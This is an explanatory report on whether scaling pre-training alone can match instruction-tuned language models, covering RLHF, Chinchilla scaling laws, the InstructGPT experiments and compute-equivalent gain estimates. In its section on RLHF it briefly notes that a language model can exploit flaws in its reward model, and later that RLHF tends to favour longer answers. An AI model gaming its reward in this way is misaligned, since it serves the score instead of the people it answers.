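# Can scaling pre-training alone match instruction-tuned language models?

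## Base models, instruction tuning and scaling curves

A language model assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of building one, a neural network learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Further training on requests and good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind ChatGPT and other assistants. In early work, this further training took a small fraction of the compute used for pre-training. Researchers have long disagreed about the relative value of the two stages. One way to measure it is to ask how much larger a base model would have to be to serve users as well as a tuned one.

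Base and instruction-tuned models can respond very differently to the same prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The output begins with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order, a stray search string about plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, names Bush and dates his two terms in two sentences, then stops.

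Both outputs contain the fact. The base model carries on as a web page might, which is what its training rewarded. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, he said, OpenAI's 2020 base model GPT-3 might bring up theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) print a case where the prompt asks what a list in a short program is for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as if completing an exam paper, while InstructGPT, the tuned version, explained the list. They add that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time, so in this case, at least, the base model had the ability but did not show it reliably.

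### From base model to assistant

During pre-training, the network reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, and each update raises the probability of the token that came next. The pre-training loss is the average error of these predictions on text outside the training set, measured as the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to the true token. Nothing in this objective refers to a user or a request. However, the distinction between base and tuned models has become a little less clear. Lambert notes in *Lecture 1* that base models are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and "mid-training", a late phase of training on selected text.

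Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on example prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to follow a question with an answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt, and their choices train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula sets the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ at σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The language model then generates answers, and reinforcement learning shifts its parameters towards the ones that score well. A penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model limits how far the language model can exploit flaws in the reward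 model.

Post-training is all training after pre-training, including SFT, RLHF and, more recently, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that tuning GPT-3 took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pre-training. That share has since grown. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 5% as much processor time as pre-training, and he expects the share to keep growing.

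Few-shot prompting is a way to get an answer from a base model without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper, defines it as placing a few worked examples in the prompt while leaving the weights unchanged. To get a French translation, the user writes out English sentences with their French versions, then an English sentence without one. The most likely continuation is then the translation. The paper typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once. A zero-shot prompt has only the instruction.

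### Parameters, tokens and compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter and token when the network makes a prediction, and about twice as much work again when the error passes back through it to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

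The same budget could also pay for a larger model and less text, or the reverse. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. With C fixed, D must equal C/(6N), so increasing the model's size reduces the second term but increases the third. The sum is lowest at some intermediate size, and a model of that size trained on the corresponding amount of text is compute-optimal.

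The fitted exponents α and β are roughly equal, so the best N and D both grow with the square root of C. For the budget of Gopher, an earlier large model, the fitted optimum was a model four times smaller trained on four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model, Chinchilla, with the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of the example above, or 20 tokens per parameter. When the exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives B ≈ 2.85A and α ≈ 0.35 for this ratio, and 2.85^(1/0.35) is about 20.

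The Chinchilla rule that model size (N) and training data (D) should grow in equal proportion has held up, but the original fit was less precise than reported. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from the published chart and refitted the formula. The exponent for model size stayed at about 0.50, but its confidence interval was more than forty times wider than the original. The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget is 40 billion parameters when fitted on one web corpus and 70 billion when fitted on another. Under the rule that preceded Chinchilla, which Lapata works through in *Lecture 21*, a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a model 29 times larger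 and only 3.5 times as much text, whereas the Chinchilla rule increases both tenfold.

Many developers deliberately depart from the optimum because smaller models cost less to run. They "over-train" a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter and accept a somewhat higher loss than they could have reached with the same compute. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) call this common practice in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*.

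"A hundred times larger" is therefore ambiguous. Increasing the parameters a hundredfold while keeping the amount of text constant multiplies the compute by 100. If the text also grows a hundredfold, following the Chinchilla rule, the compute grows 10,000-fold.

### Why each further fall in loss costs more

Along the compute-optimal path N and D both follow from C, and the formula collapses to a scaling law with one variable:

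L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. Many sentences could continue in several equally good ways. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. The constant a sets its size at a given budget, and b sets how fast it shrinks. Gadre and colleagues show that b is half of α when the exponents are equal, so an α of 0.35 gives a b of 0.175.

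If, for illustration, the loss floor is 1.8 and a model's current loss is 2.2, the reducible part is 0.4. At a loss of 2.2, the model's average uncertainty equals that of a random draw from nine equally likely tokens (e^2.2 ≈ 9). Multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible part by k^(−0.175), and inverting this relationship gives the compute needed for each further reduction in loss.

| Fall in loss | Reducible part | Compute multiple for this step | Multiple since the start |
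|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 to 2.1 | 0.4 to 0.3 | about 5 | about 5 |
| 2.1 to 2.0 | 0.3 to 0.2 | about 10 | about 50 |
| 2.0 to 1.9 | 0.2 to 0.1 | about 50 | about 2,800 |
| 1.9 to 1.8 | 0.1 to 0 | no finite amount | no finite amount |

Three equal steps require multiplying compute by 5, then 10, then 50, and a fourth is out of reach. The curve is so flat that a modest improvement can require hundreds or thousands of times more compute. These factors are also sensitive to small errors in the fitted exponent, b. With b at 0.20, the first three steps together would take about 1,000 times the starting compute, and with b at 0.15, about 10,000 times.

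Researchers can use a scaling curve to estimate how much more pre-training compute a base model would need to match a tuned model, a quantity called compute-equivalent gain. The tuned model's advantage is in the quality of its answers, which loss on web text does not measure. Researchers therefore have to plot some other score against compute, and their choice of score determines what counts as a match.

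### Four meanings of "match"

A judge compares the two models' responses to a user's plain request and picks the better one. The base model matches the tuned model if its win rate is 50%. This is the hardest test for a base model, and there is an argument that scale alone could never pass it. Even if pre-training reduced the loss to E, the lowest possible value, the model would still follow a lone question with more questions wherever web pages do. But a better predictor also makes better use of small cues that an answer is due, and in a corpus where answers usually follow questions, an answer is the most likely continuation anyway. Win rates also depend on style. Lambert observes that people often favour longer and fuller answers, and that RLHF tends to produce them.

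Giving the base model a good few-shot prompt changes what the judges' comparison measures. The examples show the model that an answer should follow, and roughly how long it should be and in what tone, so any remaining gap better reflects quality. The result depends on how much work went into the prompt, and a careless one makes tuning look more valuable than it is.

A base model matches a tuned one on a benchmark when it gets an equal score on a fixed set of questions with known answers. How the model phrases its answers matters little. On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, so the base model never has to write a reply. A base model could plausibly tie with a tuned one on benchmarks and still lose nearly every comparison on plain requests.

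The most generous standard for the base model is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 5% of the time on a problem therefore has a more than 99% chance of solving it within 100 samples. Pass@k measures what the model can produce, but this helps a user only if something, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can pick out the correct sample.

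Whether scaling pre-training alone can match instruction tuning may depend on how the two models are compared. For the same pair of models, the required increase in pre-training, expressed as a factor, might be small or even below one under repeated sampling, large on a benchmark, and undefined on plain requests if no amount of pre-training closes the gap.

### The claim

This section examines the claim that a base model would need hundreds or thousands of times more parameters or training compute to match an instruction-tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues made an early version of this claim when they wrote that RLHF did more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in model size. They also concluded that tuning was the more cost-effective investment, at least for the tasks of OpenAI's customers. The evidence comes from experiments that compare small tuned models with large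 base models, conversions of tuning gains into pre-training compute, and old extrapolations that have since been tested against later models. Researchers have also studied whether a lower loss makes a model more useful, how far prompting and sampling can make a base model behave like a tuned one, and how the gains from tuning change with data, compute and model size. Comparisons across released models provide a further check.

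## Experiments that pit small tuned models against large base models

The most direct test of the claim is to tune a small model, leave a much larger one untuned, and have people judge their answers. Ouyang and colleagues did this with GPT-3 when they developed InstructGPT.

### The InstructGPT experiment

The team started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors after screening them for sensitivity to harmful text and to the preferences of different groups. Most prompts came from customers who had tried early tuned models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models, and the contractors wrote the rest. Nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a short story, while 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas.

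Each of the three stages of tuning had its own data. For SFT, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the models on these for 16 passes. The loss on held-out answers stopped improving after the first pass, but the team continued because people liked the models' answers better after further passes. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so this produced far more comparisons than prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, since the reward model scored the answers. The team also mixed in some ordinary pre-training here, to protect abilities that reinforcement learning was eroding. Unless the paper states otherwise, "InstructGPT" refers to the version trained with this mix.

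To compare many models on one scale, labellers judged each model's answers against those of the 175B SFT model, whose quality was near the middle of the range. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. GPT-3 was tested both with and without a few-shot prompt in front of the user's request. Two authors competed to write that prompt, spending an hour each, and the winner was the prompt that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

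Labellers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which is about 135 times larger, even when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. When both models had 175B parameters, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71% with prompted GPT-3, with margins of error of 3 and 4 percentage points. The logistic formula used for reward models converts these win rates to leads of 1.73 and 0.90 points, so one hour's work on a prompt closed about half of the gap.

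The models also differed in how often they made up information, which is easier to check than preference. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT did so 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

### How little size helped the base model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the chart of win rates by size to express the gains from prompting and tuning as equivalent increases in model size. By their reading, adding the few-shot prompt raised GPT-3's win rate more than scaling the plain model from its smallest size to its largest, a 130-fold increase. SFT added more than a further 30-fold increase would have, and RLHF more than another 130-fold. They combine the SFT and RLHF gains into a factor of "more than 3,900".

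Tuning also took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report their compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine doing 10^15 operations a second completes in a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Training run (175B model) | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF, with pre-training mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

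Every size of GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so pre-training the 1.3B model took about 27 petaflop/s-days by the 6ND rule. RLHF on the largest model used more than twice as much compute as that. These figures exclude the contractors' pay, and post-training's share of compute has grown since then. They still explain why the team thought tuning was a better investment than a hundredfold increase in size.

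### A lower bound at one scale

The experiment shows that a base model would need more than 175B parameters, about 135 times as many as the 1.3B InstructGPT, to match it. GPT-3 at 175B had not caught up and there was no larger GPT-3 to test, so the required size could be 200 times that of the tuned model or 20,000 times, or no size might be enough. For the 175B InstructGPT, the experiment shows only that a base model would have to be larger than the tuned one, since the only base models available were the same size or smaller. The claim that GPT-3 would have needed 17.5 trillion parameters to match it assumes that what held between 1.3B and 175B also holds between 175B and a model that nobody had built.

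As with loss, extrapolating from a shallow curve is risky because a small error in a measured win rate greatly shifts the estimated crossing point. The curve could also bend upwards beyond 175B parameters, or level off well below 50%.

OpenAI could also have trained a better base model than GPT-3 with the same compute. GPT-3 had 175B parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that 20 was optimal. Davidson and colleagues note that comparisons of this kind should use compute-optimal models from one family, but that published results rarely allow it. The "more than 135 times" figure therefore applies only to GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it.

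### Whose preferences, and on which prompts

Davidson and colleagues call the preference measure overly optimistic, because the reinforcement learning optimised for this kind of judgement. This is a fair objection to treating the factor as a general measure of ability, but it has less force against the result itself, since Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model whose answers people would prefer. They also tested whether InstructGPT had only learned the tastes of the people who trained it. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models fitted to some of the labellers predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for the labellers they were fitted to. However, the second group came from the same hiring companies, and all of the labellers were judging answers to requests that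 other people had written.

The prompts may have favoured the tuned models too. Customers had written them for early versions of InstructGPT, so they tended to be plain instructions. The team acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which were often phrased as text to be continued. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is the study's strongest evidence that phrasing alone did not explain the gap.

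The customers were still an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the group leaned towards people in the company's networks. Over 96% of the data was in English. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Tuning would have had less room to help customers who mostly wanted facts looked up or passages translated.

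### Tests on which tuning hurt

Ouyang and colleagues also ran their models on standard language benchmarks, and the base model sometimes won. DROP's questions about a passage require counting or arithmetic. In SQuADv2, the answer to each question is either a phrase in a passage or missing from it. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a short description. The scores below are for prompts without worked examples.

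| Test | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 17.7 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| SQuADv2 | 52.0 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| French to English | 30.7 | 35.0 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 54.9 | 67.3 | 78.1 | 80.7 |

On DROP, the largest InstructGPT scored below the smallest GPT-3, so tuning lowered the score by more than a 130-fold increase in size had raised it. On translation, it scored below a base model 29 times smaller. Tuning improved its HellaSwag score a little. If the trend from 6B to 175B continued, slightly more than doubling the base model's size would produce the same gain.

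Worked examples in the prompt recovered much of the lost performance. With them, the 175B InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP against GPT-3's 35.3, and the two models tied on SQuADv2 at about 70. Translation scores recovered only partly, to 36.8 against GPT-3's 39.9. On these tests, the tuned model, rather than the base model, needed a few-shot prompt to show its ability. It had probably kept most of the ability needed for DROP but answered in a form that the scoring penalised. The tests compare an answer's wording with a short reference answer, so a full, polite sentence can lose marks.

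The largest apparent gains from tuning should be interpreted cautiously. Davidson and colleagues credit InstructGPT with a factor of more than 130 on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and on two summarisation datasets. On TruthfulQA, an automatic grader rated 28.5% of the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers both truthful and informative, compared with 25.1% for the 175B GPT-3. But when people graded the answers, the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In the conference version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains from RLHF.

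The summarisation results are weaker still. The published scores for the two sets are identical for all twelve models, which is probably a copying error. GPT-3's score also barely changed between 6B (0.197) and 175B (0.196). When the base model's curve is flat, even a trivial gain from tuning is larger than the gain from any increase in size. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a very large factor may only mean that extra compute does not help on that test.

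### Human feedback against a larger supervised model

Two years before InstructGPT, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar comparison on a single task, summarising Reddit posts. People chose between a model's summary and the one the post's author had written. They preferred the summary from a 1.3B model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

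The larger model in this case had already been tuned on a big set of human-written summaries, from which it learned the task and roughly how long an answer should be. The result therefore measures what RLHF adds to SFT, which is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in model size. The InstructGPT comparison also includes the benefit of training the model to answer at all, so a larger factor there is unsurprising.

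Stiennon and colleagues also measured how much of the advantage came from length. Their feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, within a limit of 48 tokens. At 6.7B parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training. After the correction, people still preferred the 6.7B feedback model's summaries to those written by the Reddit posters themselves about 65% of the time. Open-ended chat has no such limit, so style could account for more of a win rate there. The InstructGPT study has no comparable correction for its headline result.

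### T5 and LLaMA

Most instruction tuning on public data has used SFT alone. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared open models, most of them tuned this way, with their base models. It averaged scores on five benchmarks covering exam knowledge, difficult instructions, arithmetic based on passages, cause and effect, and programming. All except the programming benchmark put worked examples in the prompt, which gave the base models some help.

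Their most striking result is that the smallest Flan-T5 outperformed the largest T5. T5 is a family of models from Google, and Flan-T5 is T5 tuned on the Flan collection of 15 million examples from more than 1,800 tasks. The table below also covers Meta's LLaMA models. Its base scores were calculated by subtracting the published gains from the tuned scores. StableVicuna is the only tuned model in the table that was also trained on human feedback.

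| Base model | Base average | Tuned version | Tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B | 18.2 | Flan-T5 | 47.4 |
| T5 11B | 21.3 | Flan-T5 | 50.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 27.6 | Alpaca-LoRA | 31.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 38.2 | StableVicuna | 40.9 |
| LLaMA 30B | 45.0 | Alpaca-LoRA | 48.6 |

Moving from the 3B to the 11B T5 added about 3 points, while tuning the 3B model added 29. If a straight line through the two base scores held, matching the gain from tuning would take a model about 200,000 times larger. That estimate reflects how T5 was trained more than the effect of tuning, because T5 learned by filling in gaps in text and the untuned model had little practice at continuing a prompt. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, the untuned model scored 23.3% at 3B and 25.2% at 11B, about what guessing would give, so there is no scaling trend to extrapolate.

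LLaMA allows a better estimate because its base models improve steadily with size and the tuned scores fall between them. At 7B, tuning added 3.5 points, while moving to the 13B base model added 10.6. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale shows that tuning was equivalent to using a base model about 1.2 times as large at 7B and 1.4 times as large at 13B. These small factors are the most reliable in this group of experiments because they require no extrapolation.

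Part of the difference comes from the tuning data. The LLaMA models mostly learned from conversations with ChatGPT or text written by GPT-3, and Chia and colleagues found that imitating other models this way did little for problem-solving. The Flan collection consists of human-annotated tasks, many of them closer in form to a benchmark. OPT-IML, a 30B model tuned on another large collection of tasks, also gained 16.5 points over its base model. Evaluators would conclude that tuning beats any realistic amount of scale if they picked Flan-T5, but that it hardly matters if they picked Vicuna, a chat model whose average rose by one point.

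Benchmark scores are a limited guide to how well the models serve users. Chia and colleagues had ChatGPT grade answers to 200 writing prompts from 1 to 5. The 11B Flan-T5 scored 2.6 for relevance, while Flan-Alpaca, a model of the same size and family tuned on text from GPT-3, scored 3.5. Flan-Alpaca did worse than Flan-T5 on the benchmarks.

Ouyang and colleagues had found the same split at a much larger scale. They tuned one copy of the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN (a forerunner of the Flan collection) and another on T0, using about a million examples from each of these public collections. On customers' prompts, both versions were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. InstructGPT had learned from far fewer human-written answers, but they addressed the kind of request that customers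 made.

Instruction tuning raised DCLM-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 2.1% to 52.5%. DCLM-7B is an open 7B base model that the DataComp-LM project released in 2024. The gain could come from learning to set out a solution as well as from learning maths. Without larger base models trained on the same data, it is also unclear how much larger a base model would have to be to match the tuned one.

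### Skills that labels can teach and facts that they cannot

Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, systematically studied which tasks gain from a little extra training. They did 7,680 training runs, using T5 models of four sizes (77 million to 3 billion parameters) and 12 tasks, with between 32 and 2,048 labelled examples of each task. This training is narrower than instruction tuning because each model learns only the task it is then tested on, so the experiment shows what tuning can do under favourable conditions.

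One experiment compared the 800-million-parameter T5 with the 175B GPT-3, which had up to 64 examples in its prompt and no further training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, T5 scored 65.0% after tuning on 32 labelled examples and 77.0% after tuning on 128, just below GPT-3's 77.5%. The 96 extra examples nearly closed the gap with a model more than 200 times larger. The difference in training compute was smaller than the difference in size, because T5 was trained on about three times as much text. T5 needed 512 examples to overtake GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 2,048 on DROP.

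Whether tuning helps on a benchmark depends heavily on how closely the tuning data resembles the benchmark, as the three DROP results in this report illustrate. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 lost almost half its DROP score after it was tuned for customers' requests. Flan-T5 gained more than 40 points, and a small T5 trained on DROP itself outscored GPT-3.

More labels helped little, however, when a question came without a passage or a list of options. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the small T5 scored 12.0% after 32 examples and 10.7% after 2,048, while GPT-3 scored 71.2%. On Natural Questions, which come from web searches, the small model rose from 5.1% to 6.3%, against GPT-3's 29.9%. Larger T5 models did much better on both sets, so increasing model size did help with these questions.

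To test whether the datasets explained this result, Kirstain and colleagues posed the same questions with and without candidate answers. They trained the smallest T5 on a version of Natural Questions limited to questions whose answers are names. Increasing the training examples from 32 to 2,048 raised its score from 14.5 to 52.5 when it had candidate answers to choose from, but only from 1.0 to 4.0 when it did not.

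Their explanation is that some tasks have a method that carries over from one question to the next, and a few hundred examples are enough to teach it. If the question is the capital of Micronesia and the options are Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, a model can rule out the two famous cities and guess between the other two. Without options, it must have learned that the capital is Palikir. Labelled examples about other countries do not contain that fact, but a larger model can retain more of its pre-training data.

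The LLaMA results fit this account. On MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, tuning changed the scores of the 7B, 13B and 30B models by between −0.9 and +3.5 points, while moving from the 7B to the 13B base model added 11 points. Flan-T5 gained more than 25 points on the same exam, but T5 had started at the level of guessing. Tuning probably taught it how to use the answer options, so its score began to reflect knowledge it already had.

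The size factor falls from hundreds to one or less as tasks depend less on knowing what the user wants and more on what the model learned in pre-training.

| Task | Result | Size of base model needed, as a multiple of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 1.3B InstructGPT beats 175B GPT-3 | more than 135 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 800M T5 with 128 labels almost ties with 175B GPT-3 | about 200 |
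| Five benchmarks, mostly with examples in the prompt | Tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B fall between base sizes | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| General knowledge with no passage or options | 800M T5 gains nothing from 2,016 more labels | about 1 |
| French to English, no examples in the prompt | 175B InstructGPT scores below 6B GPT-3 | less than 1/29 |

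## Converting a fine-tuning gain into extra pre-training compute

Most of the factors so far compare numbers of parameters, which are only a rough guide to training compute. Points on different tests are not comparable either, since eight points on a maths test may take far more scaling than eight points on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues wanted a unit that would allow comparisons across models, tests and techniques. They chose the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which takes four steps to calculate:

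1. Train a model with compute C, split optimally between parameters and tokens, and measure its score p without the technique.
2. Apply the technique to a model trained optimally with the same compute C, and measure its score p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute at which an optimally trained model without the technique would also score p*.
4. Divide the two amounts of compute: CEG = C′/C.

If a tuned model scores as well as an untuned model trained with five times the compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. A CEG of 1 means tuning did not change the score, and a CEG below 1 means tuning lowered it. Each result applies to one technique, one test and one family of models. Davidson and colleagues stress that a technique with a CEG of 5 is not as useful overall as five times the compute, since more pre-training tends to help with almost everything, while many techniques help with only one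 kind of task.

Davidson and colleagues used results from published papers on techniques such as web browsing, checking solutions and instruction tuning, and ran no experiments themselves. The papers gave the scores and at least a rough figure for C. Nobody had trained a model with exactly C′, so they had to infer it from either a larger tested model or a fitted curve.

### Bounds from larger models

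If a small model with the technique beats a larger one without it, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) must be greater than the ratio of their training compute. Toolformer, a 6.7B model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175B GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the CEG on those tests is more than 20. On question answering, Toolformer was compared with a 66B model trained with 7 times as much compute, which gives a lower bound of 7. Toolformer showed no significant gain in translation, so its CEG there is about 1.

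A bound of this kind comes from a real comparison and doesn't assume a shape for the scaling curve, but it can't exceed the range of model sizes that a developer trained. Few-shot prompting on a set of language tasks and a solution checker on GSM8K have little in common, yet both have a bound of 26 because in each case a GPT-3 with 6 or 7 billion parameters beat the 175B version. A text-retrieval system has a bound of 43 on one dataset because its developers' baselines ran from 172 million to 7.5 billion parameters. A higher bound may therefore mean only that the researchers had a wider range of model sizes to compare.

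The rules for choosing comparisons also favour high estimates. When a paper offered several valid pairs of models on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues kept the pair with the highest CEG unless they had a specific reason to reject it.

### Fitting a line

If no small tuned model beats a larger untuned one, or if the bound is too loose to be useful, a fitted curve can supply C′. The simplest choice is log-linear, meaning that the score rises by the same number of points each time compute grows by the same factor:

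score = k + m·log C

Multiplying compute by r then adds s = m·log r points. A technique that adds g points is worth a multiple whose logarithm is g/m. Substituting for m gives

CEG = r^(g/s)

In words, take the known increase in compute and raise it to the power of the technique's gain divided by the gain from scaling.

One of their examples uses OpenAI's research on solving maths problems. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. One kind of verifier was trained only on whether final answers were right, and the other on human checks of every step. Training on the step checks raised the solve rate by about 8 percentage points. With the verifier trained on final answers, a model that took roughly 200 times more compute scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller model, a gain of 20 points. The compute-equivalent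 gain (CEG) from training on step checks is therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8.

The scaling gain of 20 points comes from only two models. Gains of 15 and 25 points would give results that differ by a factor of three.

| Gain from 200 times more compute | CEG of an 8-point gain |
|---|---|
| 15 points | about 17 |
| 20 points | about 8 |
| 25 points | about 5.5 |

An error in the compute figure matters less here. If the larger model had actually taken 400 times more compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) would have been 11.

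The formula is fairly safe to use here because the 8-point gain is smaller than the 20-point gain from scaling, so the matching score lies between two measured scores. When a technique adds more points than scaling did, the calculation becomes an extrapolation, and the same small errors change the estimate much more.

The estimate for LATS, a program that has a language model explore and rate many possible actions, shows how much the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. LATS scored 71 on a question-answering test called HotpotQA, 39 points more than an earlier program. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points on the same test, and Davidson and colleagues assume that GPT-4 took ten times the compute to train. The formula then gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4's lead had been 20 points, the CEG would have been about 90, and with a lead of 10 points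 it would have been about 8,000. Davidson and colleagues describe the figure of 400 as very uncertain because it relies on a line drawn through only two data points.

### The Minerva estimates

The largest numbers in the study come from Minerva, a maths model that Google researchers made by training PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific text. PaLM is a family of base models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The researchers cleaned the text so that it kept mathematical notation, which ordinary cleaning often removes. This further training used about 10% as much compute as pre-training, far more than InstructGPT's tuning. It also taught mathematics rather than how to respond to users.

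The researchers also tried majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues fitted a log-linear curve to the untuned PaLM models and obtained these estimates:

| Test | CEG of fine-tuning | CEG with majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and maths exams) | 5 | 12 |
| OCWCourses (university problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
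| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |

The same fine-tuning appears to be worth 5 times the compute on GSM8K and 1,700 times on MATH, though both are maths tests. Direct comparisons between models support part of this difference. On MATH, the 8B Minerva beat the 540B PaLM, so the fine-tuning was worth more than 67 times the compute. On GSM8K, the 62B Minerva did slightly worse than the 540B PaLM, so it was worth less than about 9 times. The part of the MATH estimate above 67 depends on the fitted line.

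With r set to 67, the ratio of 540B to 8B, a CEG of 1,700 means that fine-tuning gained about 1.8 times as many points on MATH as the 67-fold increase in size did. Voting raised this ratio of gains to about 3.3. Because the formula uses the ratio of gains as an exponent, the CEG rose 700-fold. On GSM8K, the ratio of gains stayed below one half, and voting hardly changed the result.

Taken literally, the estimate of 1.2 million times the 8B PaLM's compute would be about 18,000 times the 540B PaLM's. Davidson and colleagues say that some of these estimates seem implausibly high and take this as a sign that the log-linear model does not fit the true curve. The CEG also leaves out the extra compute needed to run voting, which multiplied the compute used for each question on the maths tests by more than 64.

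### How InstructGPT's factor reached 3,900

The "more than 3,900" figure for InstructGPT comes from multiplying the factor of 30 for SFT by the factor of 130 for RLHF.

A footnote to the same passage gives a different calculation, 4 × 130 = 520, so the paper contains two totals that differ by more than a factor of seven. The paper does not explain the 4. The 6B GPT-3 is about 4.6 times the size of the 1.3B model, and the 175B model is about 29 times the size of the 6B. The footnote may be left over from a draft that used the smaller ratio for SFT.

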